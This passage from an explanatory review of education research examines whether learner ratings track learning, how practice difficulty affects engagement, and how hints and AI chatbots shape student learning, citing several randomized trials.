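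Two further findings support the model. Ratings matched teaching effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-ability students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. They filled in the forms before that day's lecture and were rating the whole course, so the weather probably affected their mood rather than the teaching.

### The case for ratings

The classic defence of ratings relies on courses split into many sections, which have different teachers but take the same final exam. If students can recognize good teaching, sections with higher ratings should also have higher exam scores. Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) combined 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between instructor ratings and student achievement. The correlation was higher when someone other than the teacher marked the exams, so lenient marking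 is unlikely to explain it. But it was also higher when students already knew their final grades, which suggests that students base their ratings partly on their grades.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) argued in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* that the correlation came mostly from small studies. Two of the earliest had five sections each and found correlations of about 0.9 and −0.8. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, but with 50 sections, 0.28 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly report very large correlations. When Uttl and colleagues adjusted Cohen's data for this pattern, the average fell to 0.27. In their own updated meta-analysis, they found no significant correlation.

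Even Cohen's figure would not be enough for a developer who cares about retention, because it is based on the exam at the end of the same course. At the Air Force Academy, ratings correlated with current grades almost as strongly as Cohen found, but they did not identify the professors whose students did well later.

Defenders of ratings also argue that students see more of a course than anyone else does, and Uttl and colleagues accept that ratings are useful as private feedback to teachers. Ratings may also help predict who will leave. Carrell and West cite research showing that professors' ratings affect whether students drop a course and whether they take more courses in the subject. The Air Force cadets they studied had to continue either way, but users of a tutoring app can stop whenever they like, so low ratings may be an early sign that learners are about to quit a tutor that could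 have taught them.

### Ratings of AI tutors

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses. These included practice tutors, coaching agents that asked questions instead of giving answers, and role-play exercises. The trial covered about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later, then compared how much each group's results had changed from earlier years. They measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

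| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores | 0.32 SD | 0.06 to 0.59 |
| Engagement, from attendance and course activity records | −0.07 SD | −0.35 to 0.20 |
| Satisfaction, from course evaluations | −0.11 SD | −0.31 to 0.10 |

An effect of 0.32 SD is about three times the median Kraft found for education trials. A university that looked only at course evaluations or activity records would have had no reason to keep the tools. The confidence intervals are too wide to show that satisfaction stayed the same. It could have risen slightly or fallen by a larger amount.

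Students who used the tools liked them much more than the course evaluations would suggest. In a survey that about 41% of these students answered, 16 times as many said the AI had improved their educational experience as said it had worsened it. Students who thought it had helped gave "I learned a lot in this course" an average of 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among those who thought it had made things worse. But students who enjoy a course may agree with any positive statement about it, so these answers can't show whether the AI made them learn more. To test that, Li and colleagues needed the comparison with classes that did not yet have the tools.

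In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied what leads students to rate a tutor's feedback as helpful. They analysed 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. When a submission failed a test, an AI tutor gave feedback. Students could rate this feedback from 1 to 5, and did so about 38% of the time. The researchers used a language model to judge the quality of each message and how much of it the student had used in the next submission.

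Students were more likely to rate feedback as helpful if they had acted on more of it and applied it correctly. Feedback that gave sound guidance, such as an explanation or a hint, had about 1.4 times the odds of a helpful rating compared with feedback that didn't. For feedback that identified the student's mistake, the odds were about 0.6 times those for feedback that didn't. Nearly all messages identified the mistake, however, so this estimate depends on the few that didn't. The other quality measures, including whether the tutor avoided giving away the answer, had no detectable link to the ratings.

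The rating scale may have produced some of these results. A 5 meant "helpful, all fixed" and a 4 meant "helpful, not all fixed", which encouraged students to judge feedback by whether it fixed their code. Feedback that revealed the answer also led to more correct edits, probably because students copied the answer. All the measures together improved predictions of the ratings only slightly, so most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained.

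Students rated the tutor that revealed answers less often as more helpful. The course used one tutor in 2024 and another in 2025, and the later, higher-rated one revealed the answer in fewer than 1% of messages, compared with about 6% for the earlier one. The two tutors had different groups of students, and Niousha and colleagues did not measure learning, so it isn't clear whether students also learned more from the higher-rated tutor.

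Learners may also prefer a version that they don't believe teaches them best. In *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Korean adults practised spoken English with three versions of a system. One corrected their mistakes in writing. The other two rephrased what the learner had said in better English, either in a neutral voice or in a copy of the learner's own voice (the "AI Twin"). Learners enjoyed both spoken versions more than the written corrections, about which one learner said, "it really hurt my feelings."

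When Park and colleagues asked which version best supported learning, nine people chose the written corrections and nine chose the AI Twin. When they asked which version people would actually use, six chose the corrections and ten chose the AI Twin. So at least three of the nine who thought the corrections taught best would not have chosen to use them. These numbers are very small, and the researchers did not test whether anyone's English improved. But the answers show that a learner's choice between two versions can reflect comfort or enjoyment, even when the learner has thought about which one teaches more.

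### Why ratings can mislead when students' scores agree with them

Checking whether learners who give high ratings also do well on a later test can mislead a developer about whether ratings track learning. In the invented example below, version A explains each solution before the learner tries the problem, and version B asks the learner to try first. The developer randomly assigns three learners to each version.

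| Version | Learner's rating, out of 5 | Score on an unaided test a month later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40% |
| A | 4 | 50% |
| A | 5 | 60% |
| B | 2 | 50% |
| B | 3 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 70% |

Within each version, learners who rate the lessons one point higher score 10 percentage points higher, perhaps because they knew more to begin with and so found the lessons easier to enjoy and learn from. Across all six learners, the correlation between rating and score is 0.45. But version A has the higher average rating (4, versus 3 for version B) and the lower average score (50%, versus 60%). A developer who relied on that correlation and chose the version with better ratings would lower the average score by 10 percentage points.

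The overall relationship mixes two separate ones. Let $R$ be a learner's rating, $Y$ the later score and $V$ the version. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(R,Y\mid V)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid V],\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid V]\big)$$

The covariance on the left is positive when ratings and scores rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. On the right, the first term compares learners who used the same version, and the second compares the averages of different versions. In the example, these terms are 6.7 and −2.5, which add up to 4.2. Only the second term matters to a developer choosing a version, but the first can easily be larger because learners usually differ from each other more than versions do.

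This is also why the Air Force and Bocconi studies are so useful. They compared professors' average ratings with the average later results of students randomly assigned to those professors, so each professor is comparable to one version of a tutoring system.

### Testing a rating in practice

A developer can run the same kind of check on a tutoring system:

1. Randomly assign learners to several versions that differ in the features the developer plans to tune, such as how soon hints appear or how hard the problems are.
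2. Collect ratings exactly as the live system does, with the same wording and at the same moment.
3. After a delay that suits the subject, give all the learners the same unaided test, including those who never left a rating.
4. Randomly split each version's learners into two halves, then average the ratings from one half and the test scores from the other.
5. Check whether versions with higher average ratings also have higher average scores.

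The split in step 4 prevents a false positive by taking ratings and scores from different learners. Even with random assignment, one version may happen to get slightly stronger learners. If stronger learners tend to give higher ratings, that version's ratings and scores will both go up, and the two will seem to agree for a reason unrelated to the tutor. With the split, getting stronger learners by chance in one half doesn't affect the results from the other.

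Step 5 needs more than a few versions. With two, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless the versions tie, and the two five-section studies show how far a correlation from five can be from the true value. Developers who have run many randomized experiments can pool them if each included a delayed test. Those with only two or three versions are better off choosing a version by its test scores and using the ratings to find out what annoyed people.

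Missing ratings can also distort the result. If a difficult version makes some learners quit before they reach the rating screen, the remaining ratings will come from those who liked it best. When response rates differ greatly between versions, their average ratings may not be comparable.

A rating that passes this check is a good guide only to changes like the ones in the experiment. If the developer tested only changes to reply speed, a good result would be little evidence that ratings can guide decisions about when to show solutions.

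## Setting the difficulty of practice

Designers of tutors and games often aim for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. They usually do so because of the inverted-U hypothesis, that engagement rises with difficulty up to a moderate level and then falls. If the hypothesis is right, and moderate difficulty is also best for learning, a developer can improve learning by tuning difficulty for engagement. But in three experiments with educational software, people kept going longer with easier versions, at least at first, and the level of difficulty at which they learned most differed between experiments.

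Some of the best-known evidence for the inverted U came from people who chose their own challenges. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which online chess players rated their enjoyment after each game. Enjoyment peaked against opponents ranked about 262 points higher, whom they had roughly a 20% chance of beating. An older theory of motivation put the peak at a 50% chance of success. To find the peak in a mathematics game, Lomas and colleagues assigned the difficulty at random.

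### Battleship Numberline

In the game Battleship Numberline, children blow up ships and submarines by estimating where numbers fall on a number line. If a submarine is hiding at 20 on a line from 0 to 100, the player clicks where 20 should be. A click at 29 is a hit if the game accepts errors of up to 10% of the line, but a miss if it accepts only 5%. A hit sets off an explosion and earns a gold star, and a miss brings a splash and a correction. Nobody wins or loses, and players can stop whenever they like.

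Most of the play took place during school hours, through a website popular with teachers of grades 4 to 8. The first experiment covered 10,478 sessions.

| Largest error that counts as a hit | Success rate | Estimates per session | Time spent estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the line | 29% | 12.6 | 61 seconds |
| 5% of the line | 43% | 14.6 | 67 seconds |
| 10% of the line | 63% | 17.0 | 72 seconds |

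Each increase in target size led to longer play, though the difference between the smallest and largest targets was 11 seconds. Players with large targets made estimates about as accurate as everyone else's, so they did not become careless.

In other comparisons, which version of the game was more engaging depended on how engagement was measured. Players who clicked to hit hidden submarines made more estimates than those who typed a number to hit visible ships (17.0 versus 12.2), but they played for less time (60 seconds versus 73).

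The success rate was only 63% even with the largest targets, so the first experiment might have missed a decline in engagement at easier levels. Lomas and colleagues ran a second experiment of 69,642 sessions, with targets covering up to 40% of the line and time limits from 2 to 30 seconds. Larger targets and longer time limits again led to more play, among both stronger and weaker players. They found no point at which making the game easier reduced engagement, although they had little data on success rates above 90%.

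How long people played depended on more than how often they succeeded. Stronger players practising fractions played longer with a set of 45 fractions of mixed difficulty than with a set of 15 easy ones, even though they succeeded less often. Repeating a missed number straight away raised the success rate but barely affected engagement. Lomas and colleagues think players value variety.

To study learning, the researchers tracked how quickly errors shrank over the first 30 decimal estimates for the 1,392 players who had made more than 30. Players with large targets improved more slowly (p = 0.02), possibly because a player who is off by 9% of the line gets a correction when the target is small but a gold star when it is large.

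Lomas and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It covers only players who stayed for more than 30 estimates, and different kinds of player may have stayed in different versions. Weaker players improved faster, so the small-target versions would look better if more weaker players had stayed in them. But the share of weaker players differed by only 2 percentage points, which is too little to explain the result. The experiment also assigned versions to sessions rather than to children, so players could quit and restart to get another version.

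The comparison also measures learning per estimate, not total learning. In the first experiment, players with the largest targets made 35% more estimates than those with the smallest. If total learning is the number of estimates times the gain from each, they would learn less in total only if each estimate taught them at least a quarter less. Lomas and colleagues did not test players afterwards, so it is unclear which version taught more overall.

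### A geography tutor

*Evaluation of the Impact of Question Difficulty on Engagement and Learning* (Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek, 2016) varied difficulty in a free online tutor that teaches the names and locations of places on maps. The tutor predicts how likely a learner is to know each place, then chooses questions to produce a target error rate. The study randomly assigned about 37,000 learners to targets of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%. On the map of Europe, the 5% version typically began with Russia, the easiest country, while the 50% version typically asked about Serbia, the hardest, as its second question.

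| Target error rate | Learners who gave at least 10 answers | Learners who returned after more than 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 16.0% |
| 35% | 84.0% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 81.2% | 16.8% |

The four versions rank in opposite orders on early survival and return visits. For every 1,000 learners, 80 more reached the tenth answer with the 5% version than with the 50% version, but 16 fewer came back another day. The early advantage had disappeared by the hundredth answer, which 26.0% to 26.5% of learners reached in each version.

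These differences in return rates are small. Each has a margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the three harder versions. A developer can conclude that very easy questions did not bring more people back, but not that a 50% error rate is better than 20%.

Practice answers could not reveal how much people had learned, because the software was controlling how many they got right. Papoušek and colleagues therefore made every tenth question a reference question, about a place picked at random from the map, with no answer options to choose from. The first came before any other practice on that map. They then fitted a curve to the errors on these questions:

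$$\text{error rate} = a\,x^{-k}$$

Here $x$ is 1 for the first reference question on a map, 2 for the second, and so on, $a$ is the initial error rate, and $k$ measures how fast errors fall. In an invented example where $a$ is 50%, learners with a $k$ of 0.2 get the fifth reference question wrong 36% of the time, and learners with a $k$ of 0.1 get it wrong 43% of the time.

Errors fell most slowly in the 5% version, and the other three differed little. Part of the gap may have arisen because, on the map of Europe, people who already knew the countries well tended to leave the 5% version, and the less knowledgeable learners who remained probably went on making more errors. But the 5% version still came last when the researchers left out people with few answers, and when they counted only answers given after a break of at least 10 hours.

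The experiment is weaker evidence about keeping practice hard for a long time, because the software ran out of difficult places to ask about as learners mastered a map. After 40 questions, the three harder versions had similar error rates on most maps.

Papoušek and colleagues also asked learners about the difficulty once they had given 30 answers. The share who called it appropriate was highest in the 35% version (66%) and lowest in the 5% version (55%), although some dissatisfied learners had probably left by then. A developer using these opinions would have avoided the 5% version, which taught least, instead of choosing it for the number of learners who reached ten answers.

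### Math Garden

In a smaller experiment, children learned the most from the easiest practice. Math Garden is a Dutch program that adapts arithmetic problems to each child's ability, so that strong and weak pupils can have the same success rate. In *The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety*, Jansen, Louwerse and colleagues (2013) divided 207 children in grades 3 to 6 between a control group and three versions of the program, which were used for six weeks and had success rates of 60%, 75% and 90%.

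The higher the success rate, the more problems children attempted and the more their mathematics improved. Jansen and colleagues suggest that success led children to practice more, which improved their performance. Their measure of learning includes the effect of doing more problems, unlike the learning rates in the other two experiments. But the groups averaged only about 50 children, and the final test came at the end of the practice period, so it provides little evidence about retention.

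Children did not become less anxious when they succeeded more often. Anxiety about mathematics fell equally in all four groups, including the control group.

### Why the results differ

The geography and Math Garden experiments conflict less than they seem to. The geography version that clearly taught least had a target success rate of 95%, easier than any version in the Math Garden experiment. Geography learners learned at similar speeds at success rates between 50% and 80%. The geography experiment did not test rates between 80% and 95%, the range that includes Math Garden's best version, at 90%.

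Papoušek and colleagues suggest that the subject being taught explains the remaining difference. Someone who already knows where Russia is gains almost nothing from finding it again, so a tutor that asks mostly about familiar countries wastes their time. A child who can already add 38 and 47 may still become faster and more reliable by doing similar sums. This is plausible, but Battleship Numberline also trains a mathematical skill, and its players improved more slowly with easy targets. So the subject alone can't explain why easier practice reduced learning per question in the game but increased total learning in Math Garden.

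As an explanation, the amount of practice fits all three experiments better. In Math Garden, easier problems led children to attempt more of them, which may have outweighed any loss in what each problem taught. In the geography tutor, the same share of learners reached 100 answers regardless of difficulty, so the easy version didn't make up for its slower learning with more practice. The total amount of practice in Battleship Numberline is unknown.

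*Three Strikes and Who is Out?* helps explain why difficulty reduces practice. For this study, Johansson, Savi and colleagues (2026) analysed records from more than 200,000 primary-school pupils on Prowise Learn, the platform that now includes Math Garden. In the addition game, children were 6 to 15 times as likely to quit after one or more errors in a row as after a correct answer. These records can't prove that the errors caused the quitting, but Johansson and colleagues cite earlier research that found a causal effect.

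Runs of errors become much more common as the success rate falls. If each answer were independent of the last, a child with a 90% success rate would have an 8% chance of making two errors in a row at some point in a Prowise Learn game, which has ten problems. At 75% the chance would be 39%, and at 60% it would be 71%.

Where people practise may matter too, because pupils using software in school have often not chosen the subject. Papoušek and Pelánek (2017) report in *Should We Give Learners Control Over Item Difficulty?* that people who used the geography tutor in school preferred easier questions than those who used it elsewhere. If errors discourage pupils in class more than they discourage hobbyists, easier problems would also increase the pupils' practice more. This would fit the results from Battleship Numberline, which children mostly played during school hours. But none of these experiments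 randomly assigned people to practise in school or at home, and the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

If the amount of practice is the main explanation, developers should be careful about choosing problems for efficiency alone. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) used simulated students to look for ways to reduce practice on steps they had already mastered. Selecting hard problems and skipping mastered steps reduced it most. But the simulation did not include motivation, and the paper warns that students usually learn more from a lot of practice with a little repetition than from a little practice with none.

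### When people prefer moderate difficulty

The inverted U may depend partly on whether people choose the difficulty. In a follow-up to Battleship Numberline, *Is Difficulty Overrated?* (Lomas, Koedinger and colleagues, 2017) compared players randomly assigned to a level with players who picked their own, across 10,472 play sessions. The easiest levels were the most motivating for players who had no choice, while moderately difficult levels were for those who chose. This does not prove that choosing makes difficulty more attractive, because players who picked a harder level may have been keener from the start.

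Studies of ordinary video games suggest something similar. *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) analysed votes on levels from three games, including about 795,000 votes from Super Mario Maker. In all three games, players rated levels of intermediate difficulty highest, and they had generally been free to choose what to play. By contrast, in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023), software secretly adjusted the strength of an opponent in a tactical game for 311 people. The players did not notice, and the adjustments had no significant effect on their enjoyment or engagement.

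Choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Brändle and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 98 people guessed numbers produced by a series of machines and could move on at any time. People stayed longest with machines that were moderately hard to predict, even though they hadn't chosen which machines they got. They can keep learning from such a machine for several guesses, while an easy one leaves nothing to learn after the first few.

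Expectations about difficulty also seem to matter. In Super Mario Maker, players preferred levels that were about as hard as the label suggested. In Prowise Learn, children who had chosen the difficult setting were less likely to quit after errors than those on the medium setting, and children on the easy setting were more likely to quit after several errors in a row. A tutor might therefore lose fewer learners if it warned them that the next set was hard. Lomas and colleagues proposed such warnings after their first study.

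Developers can also make practice more interesting without making it easier. In 5,065 further sessions of their game, Lomas and colleagues found that a moderate amount of novelty was best for motivation. They found mixed evidence that suspense in close games also helps. Khajah, Mozer and colleagues, in *Boosting Engagement With Educational Software Using Near Wins*, tested the related idea of near wins in a fractions tutor used by thousands of students. The software randomly raised some displayed scores to just below the next star, but this had no reliable effect on whether students repeated the lesson.

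### Starting easy and making practice harder

Papoušek and colleagues recommend starting with easy questions, which lose fewer people early on, and then switching to harder ones, which teach more. Their experiment did not test this schedule. The 5% version kept more learners to the tenth answer, but the difference was gone by the hundredth. Switching the extra learners to harder questions might have held their interest, or might just have driven them away later.

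A tutor may be able to offer some easy successes without removing any difficult problems, and the easy problems may not need to come first. The University of Maryland's *Remembered Success* describes an experiment in which 281 third graders and 289 sixth graders each did one assignment of ten difficult problems and another of ten difficult problems plus five easier ones. Children in both grades preferred the longer assignment, and it made little difference whether the easier problems came at the beginning, middle or end. These results show which assignment the children liked, but not what they learned from it.

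A fixed progression from easy to hard can also be too fast for some learners and too slow for others. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed progression with adaptive difficulty in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and AI chatbot. For half of them, the problems in each module went from easy to hard in a set order. For the others, software chose each problem from four levels of difficulty, based on how many serious attempts the student had needed and how they had used the chatbot.

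Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without AI, which is above Kraft's median effect for education trials. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gain came through higher engagement, so engagement and learning rose together here. This explanation is less certain than the exam result, because the researchers randomized the order of problems, not engagement.

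Students do not always learn more from adaptive practice than from fixed practice. *The effect of adaptive versus static practicing on student learning* (2017) found no average difference in test scores between adaptive software and a version that gave everyone the same material. Higher-ability students did slightly better (0.08 SD) with the fixed material. Students used the software only modestly, which limited what either version could achieve. Still, the result is a reason to test an adaptive tutor against a well-designed fixed sequence before assuming that adaptation helps.

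### Holding an error rate

Another option is to keep the error rate near a chosen value. Papoušek and Pelánek settled on 35% for the geography tutor, partly because learners were most satisfied at that rate. Prowise Learn uses a default of 25%. Learning in the geography tutor was similar at targets of 20%, 35% and 50%, so there is little reason to search for an exact optimum. However, the results support avoiding targets near zero when teaching facts.

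A single error rate will suit some learners better than others. Among pupils who had played the addition game often enough to analyse individually, Johansson and colleagues found that each extra error in a row multiplied the odds of quitting by about 2.25 on average. The multiplier was 1.53 for a pupil one standard deviation below average in sensitivity to errors and 3.28 for a pupil one standard deviation above. Pupils who were sensitive to errors in addition also tended to be sensitive to them in subtraction (correlation 0.64). A tutoring system could therefore identify pupils who tend to quit after errors and offer them an easier problem after two misses, while keeping a moderate error rate overall. The data suggest this design, but Johansson and colleagues did not test it.

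A fixed error rate can also work against desirable difficulties. In Rohrer and Taylor's experiment, spacing led to more errors during practice but better scores four weeks later. A tutor that holds the error rate steady would respond to those extra errors by giving easier problems or scheduling the review sooner, before students had forgotten as much. The developer would have to allow more errors on spaced or mixed practice to keep its benefits.

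### Letting learners choose

Because learners differ, it may help to let them set the difficulty themselves. Papoušek and Pelánek tested this with 85,000 users of the geography tutor. After every ten questions, one group was asked whether the next ones should be harder, easier or the same, and their answers changed the target error rate by up to 20 percentage points. A second group was asked the same question, but their answers had no effect. A third group was never asked.

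Fewer learners reached 100 answers when they saw a box that didn't change the difficulty than when they saw no box, so the box itself put people off. Letting the box change the difficulty made up for only part of this loss. The three groups learned at similar rates overall. Most learners never answered the question in the box, so their practice stayed the same.

The box with no effect also allowed a comparison between people who asked for easier questions and got them and people who asked but did not. Those who got easier questions practised longer but learned more slowly. Among people who asked for harder questions, those who got them learned faster. Giving learners control therefore helped those who wanted a challenge, but let the others choose comfort over faster learning. Papoušek and Pelánek did not report whether the longer practice made up for the slower learning.

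Learners who had just got most of their answers wrong often asked for much harder questions. Papoušek and Pelánek interpret these requests as irony from people who were losing interest. A tutor that gave these learners harder questions would make things worse for them.

Math Garden also let children choose their success rate. *Self-adapting the success rate when practicing math* (Jansen, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) found that preferences varied with age, gender and ability in records from 40,329 children. In an experiment with 192 children, those who could choose seemed to appreciate it, but they did not practise more, improve more or feel more capable at mathematics. An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit.

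Papoušek and Pelánek conclude that software should adjust the difficulty automatically instead of asking learners. A developer who still wants to offer a choice could limit it to error rates between 20% and 50%, the range in which people studying geography learned at similar speeds. Learners who prefer easier questions could then have them without making almost no errors.

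## Deciding when to give help

Deciding when to give help is part of setting a problem's difficulty. A developer may pick problems that learners should get wrong a third of the time, but learners can get every one right if a button reveals the answer. The decision matters more now that a chatbot can solve almost any school exercise in seconds.

### The assistance dilemma

Koedinger and Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007, after reviewing experiments with Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics tutors used in American schools. The dilemma is that giving learners information saves them time and keeps them from getting stuck, but they often learn by working it out themselves. Koedinger and Aleven considered the right balance an open problem.

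Whether a tutor should explain a step depends on how likely the learner is to work it out alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that working out the step alone adds 1 point to the learner's score on a later test, reading an explanation adds 0.4, and getting stuck adds nothing. A learner whose chance of working out the step is $p$ gains $p$ points on average without help, so the explanation is the better choice only when $p$ is below 0.4. A tutor that treats all learners the same will be wrong for some of them, and adapting the help requires a good estimate of $p$.

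Hint sequences get around this by letting learners stop as soon as they have enough help. A student who could finish the elevator problem in Andes after hearing that the elevator was slowing didn't need the other three hints. Researchers call the last hint in a sequence the bottom-out hint. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) describes a geometry tutor in which this hint does everything short of entering the answer. It keeps students from staying stuck on a step, but it also lets them get through every step by clicking through the hints.

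### Gaming the system

*The Help Tutor* (Roll, Aleven and McLaren) cites a 2006 study in which 30% of students' actions were requests for one hint after another, made too quickly for the students to have read them. This is called hint abuse, and it is one form of gaming the system. Another is guessing systematically, such as by entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn or ticking every box until the software accepts one.

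In *Gaming the System*, Baker traces the first report of this behaviour to 1973, when students used tutoring programs through teleprinters. One high-school student called it "sleazing". Baker held a contest to find a more neutral name.

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues measured how gaming relates to learning. They studied 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 during a two-period lesson on scatterplots. Observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in a preset order, while appearing to look at someone else. They observed each pupil about eight times and recorded whether the pupil was working, chatting, idle or gaming.

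Observers saw 24% of the pupils gaming at least once, though gaming took up only 3% of class time, while chatting about other things took up 11%. Gaming had a correlation of −0.38 with scores on a test at the end of the lesson, about as strong as the link between those scores and what pupils knew beforehand (0.32). For chatting the correlation was −0.19, which could be due to chance. Since chatting took up more time than gaming, lost time probably doesn't explain why pupils who gamed scored lower.

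Pupils who gamed a lot also started out knowing very little, so Baker and colleagues compared them with equally weak pupils.

| Pupils | Score before the lesson | Score after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 who gamed most | 8% | 44% |
| The 24 who started equally low and never gamed | 7% | 68% |
| All 53 who never gamed | 49% | 78% |

The difference of 24 percentage points between the first two groups is large, but one of them had only eight pupils and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Pupils who talked more about the mathematics, with the teacher or each other, also scored lower (a correlation of −0.24). Discussing mathematics probably doesn't make pupils worse at it. More likely, struggling pupils asked more questions. Struggling pupils may also game the system more, so gaming may not be the cause of their lower scores.

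Later research has repeatedly found the same negative link, which *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) reports for both short-term and long-term learning. Estimates of how many students game the system vary much more. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* puts the share at 10% to 40% across several tutoring systems, while *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a study that found 94%. These estimates depend heavily on the definition of gaming, because a student who clicks through hints once can count the same as one who does it every day.

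Developers detect gaming automatically from a tutor's logs. Some detectors apply rules written by experts, such as flagging several hint requests within a few seconds, while others use machine learning on examples, and some combine the two. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) explains why developers need these detectors even if they only want to know what students have learned. If the tutor counts an answer copied from a hint as correct, it raises its estimate of the student's knowledge as much as if the student had worked the answer out. Counting every hinted step as wrong avoids this, but gives no credit to a student who studied the hint and understood it.

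Laboratory tests can make gaming look easier to stop than it is. A colleague told Baker that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to. In the classrooms his team observed, students typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

### When reading the answer helps

A student who clicks straight to the last ("bottom-out") hint may be looking for a worked example. Practice tests barely outperformed worked examples in the school experiments that Dietrichson and colleagues reviewed, so studying a solution can be a good use of time. Shih and colleagues reasoned that students who learn from a bottom-out hint would spend time thinking about it, either before typing the answer or just afterwards.

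The geometry tutor recorded only when students clicked or typed, so the researchers estimated thinking time from the gaps:

$$\text{hint time} = (T_1 - E) + (T_2 - U)$$

Here $T_1$ is the student's typical time between seeing the last hint and entering the answer, and $E$ is the time the student needs just to type it. $T_2$ is the typical time until the student's first action on the next step, and $U$ is that same time when the student solved the previous step without a bottom-out hint. For example, if a student takes 7 seconds to enter an answer, including 1 second of typing, and then 10 seconds to begin the next step instead of the usual 8, the hint time is (7 − 1) + (10 − 8) = 8 seconds.

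Among 18 students using the ordinary version of the tutor, hint time correlated at 0.48 with improvement between two tests, compared with 0.23 for total time in the tutor. Among another 19 students, who had to justify each answer by naming a theorem, the correlation between hint time and improvement was 0.41. These groups are small, and careful students may both read hints slowly and learn more for other reasons. But the results are a good reason not to penalize every student who goes straight to the answer. A detector that also considers what the student does next could avoid flagging careful readers.

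Researchers on help-seeking similarly distinguish instrumental requests, which aim at understanding, from executive requests, which aim at getting the task done. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) found that students who used a chatbot more tended to do worse on the exam, particularly when they made executive requests.

### A chatbot during mathematics practice

Researchers have to control who gets easy answers to find out whether those answers cause the poorer results. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised it, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

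During practice, one group had only textbooks and course notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, a plain chat interface to the language model GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the same interface but followed instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints instead of answers. The researchers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions.

| Compared with the textbook group | Plain chat | Guarded tutor |
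|---|---|---|
| Practice grades | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Unaided exam grades | 17% lower | About the same |
| How pupils thought they had done | About as well | Better |

The percentages are relative to the textbook group's average. If that average were, hypothetically, 30 points out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the plain-chat group would have scored 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the guarded-tutor group 68 and 30.

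A developer who saw only the practice grades would have called both chatbots a success, and asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the plain-chat group felt they had learned as much as everyone else, and the guarded-tutor group thought they had done better than they had.

Most pupils with the plain chat asked it for the answer. The chat was right only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its mistakes. The guarded tutor both withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, which complicates the comparison. Some of the plain chat's harm may have come from its mistakes rather than from giving answers on request.

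The trial is also less precise than a trial of a thousand pupils would usually be, because the researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms, as the US broadcaster KQED reported, and there were only about fifty. The exam came at the end of each session, so the trial did not measure what pupils remembered weeks later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the guarded tutor used fairly simple instructions, so a better one might raise exam scores above those of pupils with textbooks.

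### Giving up when the assistant is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Some participants had an assistant, GPT-5, which the researchers had given each problem and its correct solution to avoid wrong answers. These participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

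In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple subtraction to three-step calculations. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and skipping or giving a wrong answer did not affect their pay. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. The table shows results for the last three problems in each experiment.

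| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using the assistant | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using the assistant | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

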